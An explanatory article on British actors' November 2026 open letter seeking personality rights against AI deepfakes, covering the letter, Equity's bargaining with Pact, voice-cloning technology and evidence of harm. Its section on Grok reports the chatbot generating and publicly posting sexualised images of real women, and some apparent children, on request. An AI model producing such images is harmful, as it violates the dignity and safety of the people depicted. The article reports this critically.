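# The November 2026 open letter by British actors on AI deepfakes and personality rights

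## What does the letter say, and who organised and signed it?

On 30 November 2026 Equity, the British trade union for actors and other performers, announced an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the UK's Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) lists Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen among the signatories. They ask the government to create "personality rights", which people could use against AI-generated imitations of themselves, and they accuse AI companies of stealing artistic work to train their models. The letter is about two hundred words long and is also a petition. Its full text is on *Protect Performers*, a page on Megaphone UK, the campaign site of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions.

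Equity has about 50,000 members across the performing arts and entertainment, according to Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses*. They include actors, dancers, singers and stage managers. The union negotiates minimum pay and conditions with employers and lobbies the government for them. It had already called for a "regime of personality rights", as Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI* reported, before the famous names signed up to the demand.

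### Replicas, deepfakes and personality rights

A digital replica is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face, body, voice or manner, made with or without that person's consent. If a film company scans an actor under contract and uses the scan to put that actor into a shot nobody filmed, the result is a digital replica. So is a fake nude that a stranger makes from a few photographs. In a statement of 30 September, Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, said performers are especially exposed because their work is highly visual and recordings of it are open to large audiences (Equity, 2026). Anyone who wants to copy a well-known actor has hours of recordings to work from. Fleming added that the risks exist for everybody.

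"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "digital replica". Claims Journal's *AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024) defined deepfakes as realistic but fabricated images, audio and video created by AI algorithms. The realism matters because a viewer or listener could mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording. An obviously cartoonish AI version of a politician is a digital replica but hardly a deepfake. In everyday use, the word also tends to imply that the person shown did not consent.

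The letter contains a complaint about copyright and a demand for personality rights, which are legal rights to control the use of one's own likeness (the features by which other people recognise someone), voice and mannerisms. Lawyers and campaigners also call these image rights or likeness rights. Copyright covers works such as a film, a song or a photograph. For example, the copyright in an actor's portrait usually belongs to the photographer and does not extend to the actor's face, in which nobody owns copyright. The UK has no general personality right.

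### The letter, paragraph by paragraph

The signatories describe themselves as performers, creative workers, and "members and supporters" of Equity. They call on the government to "urgently" introduce personality rights to protect against "unauthorised and malicious" digital replicas.

Those two adjectives could cover every replica made without consent, or only those that are also malicious. The stricter reading would exclude an advertiser who clones an actor's voice to sell insurance, or a fan who makes an affectionate AI tribute, if they had no permission but meant no harm. The later paragraph detailing the demand does not settle which reading is meant, because the signatories write there of "abusive" and "malicious" replicas and omit "unauthorised". Fleming's September statement points to the wider reading, since he asked for personality rights to tackle "the unauthorised use of Gen-AI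 digital replicas", with no test of malice.

In the second paragraph, the signatories accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft", by which they mean training on creative work without any respect for UK copyright law. Training means building an AI model from large numbers of existing texts, images, recordings or videos. The signatories defend copyright here as a protection for jobs, incomes and investment in their industries. They name no company and no work that they say was stolen, and whether such training breaks UK law is disputed.

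This charge is the angriest passage in the letter, but the signatories ask only for personality rights, not for a change in copyright law, for payment, or for companies to disclose what they trained on.

The letter then links the two subjects in a single sentence, saying that "these" generative models now pose a new threat in the form of digital replicas. The thought seems to be that companies first took performers' work and have now used it to build models that can imitate them. That grievance is easy to understand, but it is a weaker argument for personality rights, which would cover what a model produces, whereas the copyright dispute is mostly about the material used to train it. Either problem can occur without the other. A company could license every film it trains on and still sell a tool that produces fake videos of the cast. Another could copy thousands of novels without permission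 and build a model that never imitates anyone's face.

The fourth paragraph contains the case for urgency. Anyone can generate a lifelike replica, the signatories write, and make it do anything, and "there are no protections in place". That last statement comes without qualification, although UK criminal law already covers some fake intimate images. They then list three harms that they say have already happened:

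- unauthorised and malicious replicas have undermined performers' livelihoods;
- abusive sexualised videos of women have spread online;
- people have made deepfakes of politicians in order to damage democracy.

The signatories give no cases or figures for any of these harms, which is normal in a text of this length, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The harms affect different people, and only the first is specific to performers. The word "deepfakes" appears only in the third item, in quotation marks. Elsewhere the signatories write "digital replicas", although most headlines used the more familiar "deepfakes".

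The demand itself comes in the fifth paragraph. Every person, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", should have rights over their own personality. The signatories divide personality into four things: voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. (The petition page has a slip at this point, "rights over of our personality", which The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) tidied up when quoting it.)

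Of the four attributes the letter names, mannerisms and movements are less obvious than face and voice. A face or voice will identify almost anyone, but mannerisms and movements are closer to what some performers sell, since the work of a dancer or motion-capture actor can reach the screen without the performer's own face or voice. In September, Fleming described replicas as copying face, body, voice or likeness, so the letter goes further by including mannerisms and movements. These are also likely to be harder to define in a statute, because many people share a similar walk.

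Although the petition is titled "Protect Performers", the letter calls for a right that everyone could use, including schoolteachers and cabinet ministers, rather than one limited to the union's own trade. This widens the campaign's appeal. It also fits the list of harms, two of which a right for performers alone would barely address.

The signatories want rights they can use to prevent malicious replicas "being made", which goes further than having a video taken down after it has spread. They do not explain how anyone would exercise such a right against an anonymous individual. The letter contains no draft wording and no exception for satire or journalism. It also does not indicate whether a claim would be brought against the person who made the replica, the company whose tool produced it or the platform that carried it.

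In the last paragraph the signatories repeat the demand, adding the word "now", and give three purposes: to protect the arts, to stem online abuse and to defend democracy. This list matches the three harms one for one and omits the theft charge.

### The text underneath

Below the letter and the word "Signed", the petition page has a separate passage, rougher in tone, headed "Why is this important?". It says tech companies have been "helping themselves" to creative workers' intellectual property and personal data without proper consent, transparency or payment. It calls the enforcement of copyright law and of the GDPR, the data protection rules that the UK kept after leaving the European Union, "completely lacking", and urges the government to defend people against "big tech".

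None of this is in the letter, but some of the press coverage treated the explanatory passage as part of it. One version of the headline for TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action* attributed the phrase about companies "helping themselves" to the open letter. The page's design probably encourages this mistake, because Megaphone UK uses the explanatory passage as the description in link previews on social media.

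The letter and the passage below it contain different complaints about the law. In the letter, the signatories say that no protections against digital replicas exist. The complaint in the passage is that rules on copyright and personal data do exist but nobody enforces them properly. Both could be true, since the first is about replicas and the second is mainly about the material that companies collect. But quoting them as a single text makes the signatories appear to claim that the law is both missing and unenforced. Personal data appears only in the lower passage, so it is not part of what Dench or McKellen signed.

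### How many people signed, and when

The letter was gathering names well before the press heard about it. Megaphone UK shows the time at which the petition passed each milestone:

| Date and time (GMT) | Signatures reached |
|---|---|
| 19 November, 17:17 | 10 |
| 19 November, 17:49 | 25 |
| 19 November, 20:48 | 50 |
| 21 November, 10:26 | 100 |
| 23 November, 17:22 | 500 |
| 23 November, 17:36 | 1,000 |
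| 25 November, 10:25 | 5,000 |

The number of signatures barely changed for four days. Then, late on a Monday afternoon, it rose from 500 to 1,000 in fourteen minutes, and it reached 5,000 less than two days later. This pattern suggests a mass email, most likely from Equity to its members, though the timing alone does not prove this. Press coverage of the celebrities cannot explain the first 5,000 signatures, which were already in place five days before the announcement.

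Around the time of the launch, just after midnight on 30 November, The Stage's *Equity calls for legal protections against AI replicas as public support rises* reported a poll by the union in which 86% of respondents thought that permission should be required before anyone digitally replicates a person's voice or appearance. Few people would oppose that principle, Equity is campaigning on the issue, and the poll did not measure support for any particular law. Equity's film and television members were also voting on a new agreement with the producers' trade body, Pact, that includes protections on digital scanning.

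Reports of the launch gave different numbers. The A.V. Club cited 5,000 members of Equity. *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026) cited more than 6,000 people. A figure of about two dozen also circulated.

The smallest number makes sense only as a count of the well-known names. The other two probably differ because the letter's opening line includes "supporters" of Equity, so signatories need not belong to the union or even work in the arts. By the evening of 30 November, more than 6,000 people may well have signed, including 5,000 members. Alternatively, 5,000 may have been the last milestone on the counter, and the word "members" may have been added later. It is safest to say that several thousand people signed. If 5,000 of them were members, that would be about one in ten of the union, a respectable turnout for an online petition but far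 from the whole profession.

### The names at the top

The famous signatories come from film, television and the stage. Besides McKellen, Winslet and Blanchett, The A.V. Club named Olivia Colman, Kenneth Branagh, Emma Thompson and the *Succession* actor Brian Cox. The Stage's *Judi Dench and Kenneth Branagh urge Lisa Nandy to act*, written for theatre readers, featured Dench and Imelda Staunton prominently and pictured Stephen Fry and Adrian Lester alongside them. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) added Naomie Harris. Headlines about "British stars" are slightly inaccurate because Blanchett is Australian.

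Some of these people also hold office in the union. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) begins its list of signatories with Fleming, who runs Equity as general secretary, and Lynda Rooke, the union's president. It says Dench, Lester and Staunton signed as Equity trustees. Trustees of a British trade union hold its property on the members' behalf. The article also lists Sally Hawkins, Lindsay Duncan, Alan Davies and Danny Mac.

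Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, so these details should be treated with some caution. The Stage independently lists Dench, Staunton and Lester as supporters, and Equity confirms Fleming's post. Only Inquisitr includes Rooke on the list or describes the three actors as trustees. If they are trustees, three of the letter's best-known signatories have a formal role in the union that wrote it, and their support is not fully independent of it.

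## Why did Equity turn to the government in November 2026?

Equity first asked the government for a right of this kind in April 2022. Over the next four years, the union put much of its effort into bargaining with film and television producers. By November 2026 this had led to a proposed agreement that restricts how producers may use digital replicas, but people other than producers can now copy an actor too. Equity launched its open letter to Lisa Nandy on the day its members finished voting on the agreement.

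### Stop AI Stealing the Show

The campaign began with Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), a short report published seven months before ChatGPT. The union had surveyed people working in the performing arts over the winter of 2021–22 and received 430 responses, equal to less than 1% of its present membership. The sample was small, and people already worried about AI were probably the most likely to respond, so the survey is a useful early record of performers' concerns but a poor measure of how common they were.

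Among the respondents, 65% thought AI threatened jobs in the performing arts. The figure was 93% among audio artists, who do work such as narrating audiobooks. Only 18% of respondents, about 77 people, had done any work involving AI, and 79% of that group felt they had signed the contract without fully understanding their rights as performers. Nearly all respondents (94%) wanted the government to make it illegal to manipulate someone's image with AI without consent.

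Some respondents also described their own experiences. One had taken part in "what turned out to be a voice synthesis recording" without knowing what it was for. Another had worked for a large production company that required a 3D body scan for visual effects, and learned only after signing non-disclosure agreements that the production could use the scan beyond the film. Three years later, Equity was fighting producers over this sort of case.

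Equity responded by asking the government to amend the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 so that performers could control AI imitations of their performances, and to create personality rights, which it then called "image rights". It also promised members that it would negotiate new terms in its film, television and radio agreements, requiring employers to get consent and pay for any use of a performance beyond what the performer had agreed to.

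The political effort achieved little at first. The technology news site UKTN (2022) reported that the campaign had secured a parliamentary motion signed by 12 of the 650 MPs. Such motions record MPs' opinions but do not change the law. The following year Equity issued a toolkit to help performers handle AI work themselves. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers as part of its campaign*, attributed the campaign to frustration with the government's failure to intervene.

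### The argument over scanning

By mid-2024 Equity had submitted a claim to Pact, the producers' trade body, for new agreements on film and television work, including productions made for streamers such as Netflix and Disney+. The existing agreements, last negotiated in 2021 before generative AI was in wide use, contained no explicit protections against it.

A year later Pact had still not made a counterproposal on AI, and Equity organised an open letter to it. Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections* printed the text ahead of a negotiating meeting on 25 June 2025, when the letter had 1,472 signatures. Tamsin Greig, Emma D'Arcy and Alan Davies signed it, and Davies later also signed the letter to Nandy.

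The signatories claimed that "thousands of performers" on productions under these agreements had been digitally scanned without giving informed consent. They complained that they could not find out how producers recorded, stored and processed their performances and personal data. They also called AI training a "red line" and wrote that they would reject any deal without key protections on the use of their data to train AI.

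Pact gave a different account of scanning. That December, its spokesperson told Screen Daily that most productions do not scan their cast, that productions heavy in special effects had done so for years, and that producers tell performers when and why they are being scanned. Both sides may be partly right. A minority of productions could still scan thousands of people over several years, and an actor who is told about a scan on the day, already under contract and in costume, has little choice about it. Neither side gave figures for how many scans take place.

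Equity was already seeking a change in the law while its talks with producers were unresolved. In July 2025 it put forward a motion asking the Trades Union Congress to lobby for personality rights.

### Tilly Norwood and the plan for mass data requests

That autumn a dispute arose that an agreement with Pact was unlikely to settle. The production company Particle6 had introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman, as an "actor". The industry calls Norwood a synthetic performer, an invented character that is not supposed to be a copy of anybody. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, believed that Particle6 had used her image to create Norwood, and Equity supported her complaint. Particle6 denied using her image and said it had created Norwood from scratch.

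An outsider cannot easily tell who is right. Image generators learn from very large numbers of pictures. A generated face can resemble a real person because pictures of that person were among them, because somebody deliberately used a photograph of the person as a starting point, or by coincidence. The resemblance looks the same in each case, and only the company's own records could show which happened.

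Equity responded by planning mass subject access requests. Under UK data protection law, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them. The organisation must normally reply within a month, free of charge. It must supply a copy of any data it holds and explain why it has the data, where the data came from and who else has received them. A recognisable photograph or voice recording can count as personal data, so an actor could use a request to find out whether a company has their headshots or an old body scan.

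The union wanted many members to make these requests to technology companies and producers at the same time. Each request requires a separate search and reply, so thousands would take up a great deal of staff time. Equity hoped that this burden, along with whatever the replies disclosed, would push companies to negotiate collective deals on performers' rights.

The method has weaknesses as a way of investigating a case like Monroe's. A reply might show that a company holds an actor's photographs without showing that a particular synthetic face came from them. A developer with millions of unlabelled images may also say it cannot tell which ones show the actor. If that is true, the law may excuse it from searching unless the actor supplies enough identifying information. A successful request also brings the actor only information, not payment.

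### The vote on refusing scans

On 4 December 2025 Equity opened its first ballot of all its film and television members. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*, it asked whether, to win better AI safeguards, they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set".

Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, a notice on Pact's website, described the talks as constructive overall. The Canary's *Equity to ballot members over use of artificial intelligence in movies* (2025) reported significant progress on digital replicas and synthetic performers. The sticking point was Equity's demand for a rule barring producers, content owners and third parties from using performers' data to train AI without informed consent. Pact had not given assurances that satisfied the union.

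Equity held a vote about scanning, even though the main disagreement was about training, because performers can refuse to be scanned. Fleming, the union's general secretary, asked why they should agree to a scan if their employers could not guarantee that nobody would use their likeness and work without consent.

Voting closed on 18 December. IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, put turnout at 75.1% of 7,732 eligible members (Screen Daily gave the electorate as 7,746). Of the roughly 5,800 who voted, 99.6% said yes and only about two dozen said no. Morning Star reported that Equity had campaigned for a yes, with support from Adrian Lester, Hugh Bonneville and Harriet Walter. Nobody seems to have campaigned for a no. Even so, the vote is much stronger evidence of performers' views than the 2022 survey.

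The ballot still gave nobody a mandate to stop work. It was "indicative", so like an opinion poll, it showed the union and the employers how a statutory ballot would probably go. A British union must hold a statutory ballot, under rules set by Parliament, to call industrial action with legal protection. An actor who refused a scan after the indicative result would have had no such protection and could have been in breach of contract. The question was also about refusing one task, so even a statutory vote on the same wording would have authorised only action short of a strike.

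The result was still a credible threat. Fleming told Screen Daily that 90% of film and television is made under these agreements and that more than three-quarters of the artists working on those productions belong to the union. He wanted terms that went beyond those the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had won after its 2023 strike. Pact replied that it had already offered terms in line with other countries, and that Equity was asking for "future-facing protections" beyond established safeguards. It said such commitments are difficult to make when nobody knows how the technology will develop. Equity worried that by the time the uses became clear, producers would already have the recordings and scans.

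After the vote, Pact made an improved offer that included new wording on AI, according to Morning Star. Equity kept negotiating and held open the option of a statutory ballot. Meanwhile, in June 2026, its members in Wales approved a smaller deal with Welsh independent producers on programmes for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. Producers working for S4C must obtain informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

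### The offer from Pact

Equity announced the larger deal in mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relays four terms on digital replicas from a report in The Guardian:

- Producers must pay performers when they use their digital replicas.
- They must obtain permission for each project. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) describes this as ruling out "blanket consent", so a company that scanned an actor for one series could not put the replica into another on the strength of the first signature.
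- They must limit access to a replica to people with a legitimate business need. An effects artist working on the scene would presumably qualify, and a colleague who was merely curious would not.
- They may not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". Without this rule, producers could finish scenes with copies of the people on strike. The qualification means that any use for which the agreement does not require consent could continue.

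Equity's public summary confirms that the deal protects digital likenesses but does not give these details, and the contract may contain further conditions or exceptions. None of the four terms requires a producer to delete a replica when a project ends. The producer would need new permission to reuse the file, but the file could stay on a server for years, where someone might steal it, or pass to a new owner if the company were sold. The access rule reduces these risks, but a duty to delete the file would remove them.

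The bigger gap is in the terms on training. According to EconoTimes, Equity told members that the offer contains no explicit protections against the use of performances to train AI systems. The signatories of the June 2025 letter had called such protections a red line and said they would refuse any deal without them. Seventeen months later, Equity gave way on training and recommended a deal that lacked them. Fleming nevertheless called the result "the best AI provisions in the business", in a statement quoted in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). That may be a fair description of the terms on replicas.

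Members had good reasons to accept the deal. Minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1% over three years, with 17% of that in the first year, and the minimum engagement fee for television would rise by 9%. The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so performers would receive further payments sooner. Casting directors would have to give at least 72 hours' notice for self-tapes, the audition videos that actors record at home. Members had to accept or reject the package as a whole, so a no vote over training would have put these gains at risk.

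C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) quotes the union calling these the first collective AI protections in British film and television. The S4C agreement came five months earlier and also covers AI, so the description is true only if it excludes Welsh-language television or treats the two deals as one effort.

Nearly 8,000 members could vote between 16 November and noon on 30 November. No result appears to have been reported by 5 December. If members accept the offer, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. AI training could then stay outside the contract for three years unless the two sides agree to reopen the contract, although Pact promised in 2025 to keep talking as the technology develops.

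### What a union contract cannot do

Even a perfect agreement with Pact would not address most of the harms listed in the open letter. A contract binds only the parties to it, a principle that lawyers call privity. The Pact terms take effect when a producer engages a performer under the agreement, and they give that performer a claim against that producer. They do not bind someone who takes an actor's face from a film trailer and puts it into a pornographic video, the developer of the app used to make the video, or the platform that hosts it, and Equity cannot make any of them sign.

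Monroe's complaint shows the same difficulty inside the entertainment business. Suppose a company did build a synthetic actor from photographs it found online. Unless it had also hired the person in them under a union agreement, she would have no contract to base a claim on, and a rule requiring consent for each project would not help her.

Many performers are also outside the agreement. It covers featured artists and stunt performers in film and television, but the most anxious group in the 2022 survey was audio artists, who do much of their work in audiobooks and advertising. Equity can seek separate agreements in those fields, employer by employer, but these would not protect a narrator whose voice is cloned by a company that has never hired a narrator. Politicians and members of the public, for whom the letter also seeks rights, have no union agreement covering their faces.

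The main reason for going to Parliament is that a statute can impose duties on people who never agreed to them, and this applies whether or not the Pact deal passes. An Act could give Monroe, a narrator or a schoolteacher a claim against a stranger, although its value would depend on how Parliament wrote it and whether the person could find anyone to sue. An Act could also help Equity in bargaining, since producers would find it harder to refuse by contract what the law already required.

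Fleming had put more emphasis on bargaining in December 2025. In a statement published by The Canary that month, he accused technology companies of stealing from artists while the government worried about whether to act, and said union-negotiated agreements were the way to protect performers' AI rights. But technology companies are not parties to those agreements. After the ballot, he repeated the accusation in The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*, adding that the companies took performers' work or likeness to train AI models.

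By the following autumn the government had also become more receptive. Earlier in 2026 it had committed to exploring a digital replica or personality right. BECS, which collects royalties for performers, welcomed the commitment in *The Government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday*. In September Nandy promised to tackle abusive and non-consensual images, and Equity responded by calling on her to back personality rights. The petition began collecting names on 19 November, while Equity was also asking its film and television members to approve a separate set of protections in the Pact offer, on which voting had opened three days earlier.

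## How much harm are digital replicas doing?

The letter lists harms to performers' livelihoods, to women and to democracy. The evidence is by far the strongest for harm to women. Voice artists are losing some work to AI, though seldom to copies of their own voices, and researchers have found little sign that political deepfakes change votes. All three claims depend on the premise that anyone can make a lifelike replica, which is close to true by late 2026.

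### How a model imitates a voice or a face

A voice-cloning model learns how people generally speak before it imitates a specific person. Its developers train it on a huge number of recordings. The Chinese company Alibaba used more than five million hours for Qwen3-TTS, which it released in January 2026. Software converts each recording into a series of numerical codes, some representing the words and others the fine detail of the sound. The model learns to predict these codes from written text, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. To clone a voice, the model uses a short clip of the speaker and the text to be spoken, and predicts codes that fit both. A decoder then turns the codes into sound.

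Because the model has already learned speech in general, the clip can be very short. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) says three seconds are enough, and anyone can download the model for free. In November the San Francisco company Zyphra released a smaller model, which *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) says can run in real time on a laptop or smartphone. When a model runs on the user's own phone, no company can refuse a request or keep a record of it.

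Zyphra's voice clones scored 81 out of 100 on an automated test of how closely they resembled a recording of the person imitated, while a second genuine recording of the same person scored 74. A real voice varies from one recording to another, so a clone that closely matches its sample can score higher. Zyphra had also used the same measure to improve the model, which inflates the clones' score.

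Video is more demanding. HeyGen, a company that sells AI presenters, runs its system on more than 5,000 specialised chips. HeyGen Research's *Avatar V* (2026) explains that most earlier systems worked from a single photograph, so the model had to guess what the person's teeth, profile and smile looked like. HeyGen's system works from a video of a few seconds to several minutes. The user adds a soundtrack and a written description of a scene, and the system generates the person speaking in it. It can also clone the voice from ten seconds of sound. Longer footage lets the model copy the rhythm of someone's speech, their habitual expressions and their gestures, which are roughly the "mannerisms" and "movements" that the letter's signatories want to control.

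A voicemail greeting is now long enough to clone a schoolteacher's voice, so Fleming's argument that performers are exposed because so many recordings of them exist needs adjusting. An actor's thirty years of films still allow a better copy, because they provide clean sound, every angle of the face and a full range of moods. There is also more reason to copy an actor, since audiences already want to see and hear them.

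*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested how convincing voice clones are. It played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings, using the real and cloned voices of 100 American public figures, and asked whether both came from the same person. When one recording was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of one speaker from different occasions. For genuine recordings of two different people, the figure was 26%.

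In most of these trials, the listener could not name the speaker. People who have listened to Judi Dench for decades would probably do better, since earlier research found that familiarity helps.

Listeners are also poor at recognising artificial voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues in which participants mistook a voice clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, participants did worse than guessing. They often mistook AI voices for human ones and also mistook human voices for AI.

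### Performers' livelihoods

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, made recordings in 2021 for the Swedish technology firm ReadSpeaker. She understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to the company's website, where she found "Iona", an AI voice that ReadSpeaker was marketing with a picture of a red-haired woman in a Scottish glen. In 2025 the train operator ScotRail began using Iona for announcements in place of recordings by human announcers.

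In BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*, Potter said she was "absolutely certain" that the voice was hers. ReadSpeaker replied that it had "comprehensively addressed" her concerns with her lawyer several times. It did not confirm or deny in that reply that it had built Iona from her recordings, though it says all its products are based on human voices. Potter also complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, which told her that the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data.

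Potter's financial loss is harder to establish than her distress. ScotRail might never have hired her, although she offered to record the announcements herself. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* quotes Liam Budd of Equity as saying she was competing with "a low-quality clone of her own voice". Passengers had complained that Iona sounded robotic, so the copy could also have harmed her reputation with anyone who recognised her voice. But no client appears to have said publicly that it chose Iona over Potter.

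BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reported that ScotRail at first refused to remove the voice and then changed its mind. The replacement, launched in December 2025, is also an AI voice. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, identified the source of the new voice as Vannessa Sloan, a ScotRail employee. If Sloan agreed to this, as seems likely, the complaint about consent no longer applies, but there is still no job for a voiceover artist.

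Two better-known British cases show less sign of lost income. In 2023 Stephen Fry told a London audience that someone had cloned his voice from his *Harry Potter* audiobooks and used it to narrate a historical documentary. In 2024 David Attenborough said he was "profoundly disturbed" to learn of AI copies of his voice. Both men could expect the press to cover their complaints, and neither needs the next recording job to pay the rent. A fake narration by Fry may well deprive somebody of a fee, but that could just as easily be a jobbing narrator the producers would otherwise have hired.

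For working performers, the largest British survey is the one CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, carried out in 2024 for BECS, the royalty-collecting society. CREATe's *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024) had 2,469 respondents, all BECS members. 19% had been asked to provide images or audio for a digital lookalike or soundalike, and 8% said someone had made one without their consent, according to the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey* (2024). If everybody answered the question, that 8% is about 200 people.

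The figure is worrying for a technology that was still fairly new, but it is imprecise. Performers can be wrong about whether a synthetic voice is theirs, and many will never find out that a company has copied their voice. The 19% should not count as harm, because a request for a scan may come with a proper contract and a fee.

In the same survey, performers' median earnings were £17,500 a year, less than a full-time worker on the minimum wage would earn, and £7,500 for disabled performers. AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Most respondents reported falling initial fees, and 84% said their residuals and royalties were declining in value. Almost all had seen more buyouts, which pay one lump sum and nothing afterwards. BECS campaigns for new payments to performers, so it had an interest in publicising low earnings. Still, people on such incomes can hardly afford to lose a few days' work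 to a replica, or to turn down a contract with bad AI terms.

Surveys of voice artists come closer to measuring lost work. The US-based National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) collected 1,379 responses in January and February 2026. Of the respondents, 21% (about 290 people) said they had knowingly lost work to AI-generated voices, six points more than in 2025, according to a press release that KBEW 98 Country published as *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*. The headline seems to use the 2025 figure.

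NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) found its respondents mainly through social media posts and voiceover groups, and people with a grievance about AI were probably more likely to take part. The survey also asked how respondents had learned of the loss. One possible answer was that the client had told them, which is good evidence. Another was that work from a client had stopped with little or no notice, which is weaker evidence because clients stop sending work for many reasons. Only a third answer, that the respondent had heard a synthetic version of their own voice "in the wild", involves a digital replica. The others could apply to any AI voice, including one that imitates nobody in particular.

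This distinction matters a great deal to the letter's case, because a company that replaces its telephone menu with a generic AI voice takes work from a voice artist without copying anyone's personality. According to ArtsProfessional, Budd thought the work most at risk was e-learning, automated phone systems and call-waiting messages. Many voice artists earn a large part of their income from these jobs, and the customer rarely cares whose voice it is.

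The limited evidence on voice artists' incomes in Britain is mixed. In a UK voiceover company's survey of its subscribers for its *State of the Industry Report 2025*, about 65% reported a fall in income and nearly 25% a rise. The company did not publish the number of replies. A year earlier, almost three-quarters had reported a fall and only 13% a rise. If cloning were steadily destroying the trade, one would expect these figures to get worse as the technology improved. They may look better partly because some of the people who were doing worst had left.

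More than half of the respondents (55%) named the contraction of the creative industries as their main concern about AI, while only 17% named unauthorised cloning. About 38% said they would consider having their voice cloned if proper controls were in place.

Campaigners also use evidence of fear. The 93% of audio artists who told Equity in 2022 that AI threatened jobs were making a reasonable prediction, not reporting a loss. Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* notes that replicas were also a growing concern in responses to the government's consultation, particularly for performers. In early 2026 Equity and other creative organisations published *Brave New World*, a compilation of their surveys from 2023 to 2025. It ranks performers among those whom AI has hit hardest and warns that Britain is close to "losing an entire sector", as The Stage reported. The surveys also cover illustrators, photographers,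 authors and musicians, and much of the harm to those groups comes from AI-generated pictures, text and music that don't involve a replica of a person.

The evidence on livelihoods is therefore moderate for unauthorised copying and for the loss of voice work to AI, but weak for the letter's narrower claim that unauthorised and malicious replicas are causing that loss. Most of the harm falls on working performers, especially those who do anonymous voice jobs. The stars listed first among the signatories have more recordings to copy, but they also have lawyers and a public that wants the original.

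### Sexualised images of women

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the original picture. The user needed no technical skill or special app, and the woman, her friends and her employer could all see the image.

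AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 images that Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January. Roughly half showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The New York Times counted 4.4 million Grok images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

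The campaign group's total is higher partly because it covered a slightly longer period and included men and children. The group counted people in swimwear as well as those in underwear or sexual poses, and it did not establish how many of the images were made from photographs of real people who had not consented. All of these totals are of images rather than victims. One woman might appear in dozens of images, and some of the people shown did not exist. Even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real women without their consent, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

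X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and a few days later announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then the images had been public for up to two weeks, and anybody could have saved them.

Grok's output could be counted because, unusually, it was public. Most "nudification" apps send the image only to the person who asked for it. The Home Office has used an estimate that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. That figure began as a forecast and covers deepfakes of every kind, so it gives little idea of how many were sexual images.

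Surveys differ widely on how many people have been depicted in sexual deepfakes. In a 2025 survey of about 1,700 people in England and Wales, commissioned by the office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, 7% said they had been depicted in a sexual or intimate deepfake. Taken literally, this would mean more than three million people. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found a rate of 2.2%. The problem grew between the two surveys, but surveys are also unreliable for rare experiences, because a few careless answers can double the result. The true British figure could be well below 7% and still amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

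There is much less doubt about who appears in the videos. In 2023 the US company Security Hero examined more than 95,000 deepfake videos online and found that 98% were pornographic. Of the people in the pornographic videos, 99% were women and 94% worked in entertainment. These figures are three years old and date from when a good video took effort to make, which made famous people more likely targets. In 2024 Channel 4 News found almost 4,000 famous people on the five most popular deepfake pornography sites, 255 of them British.

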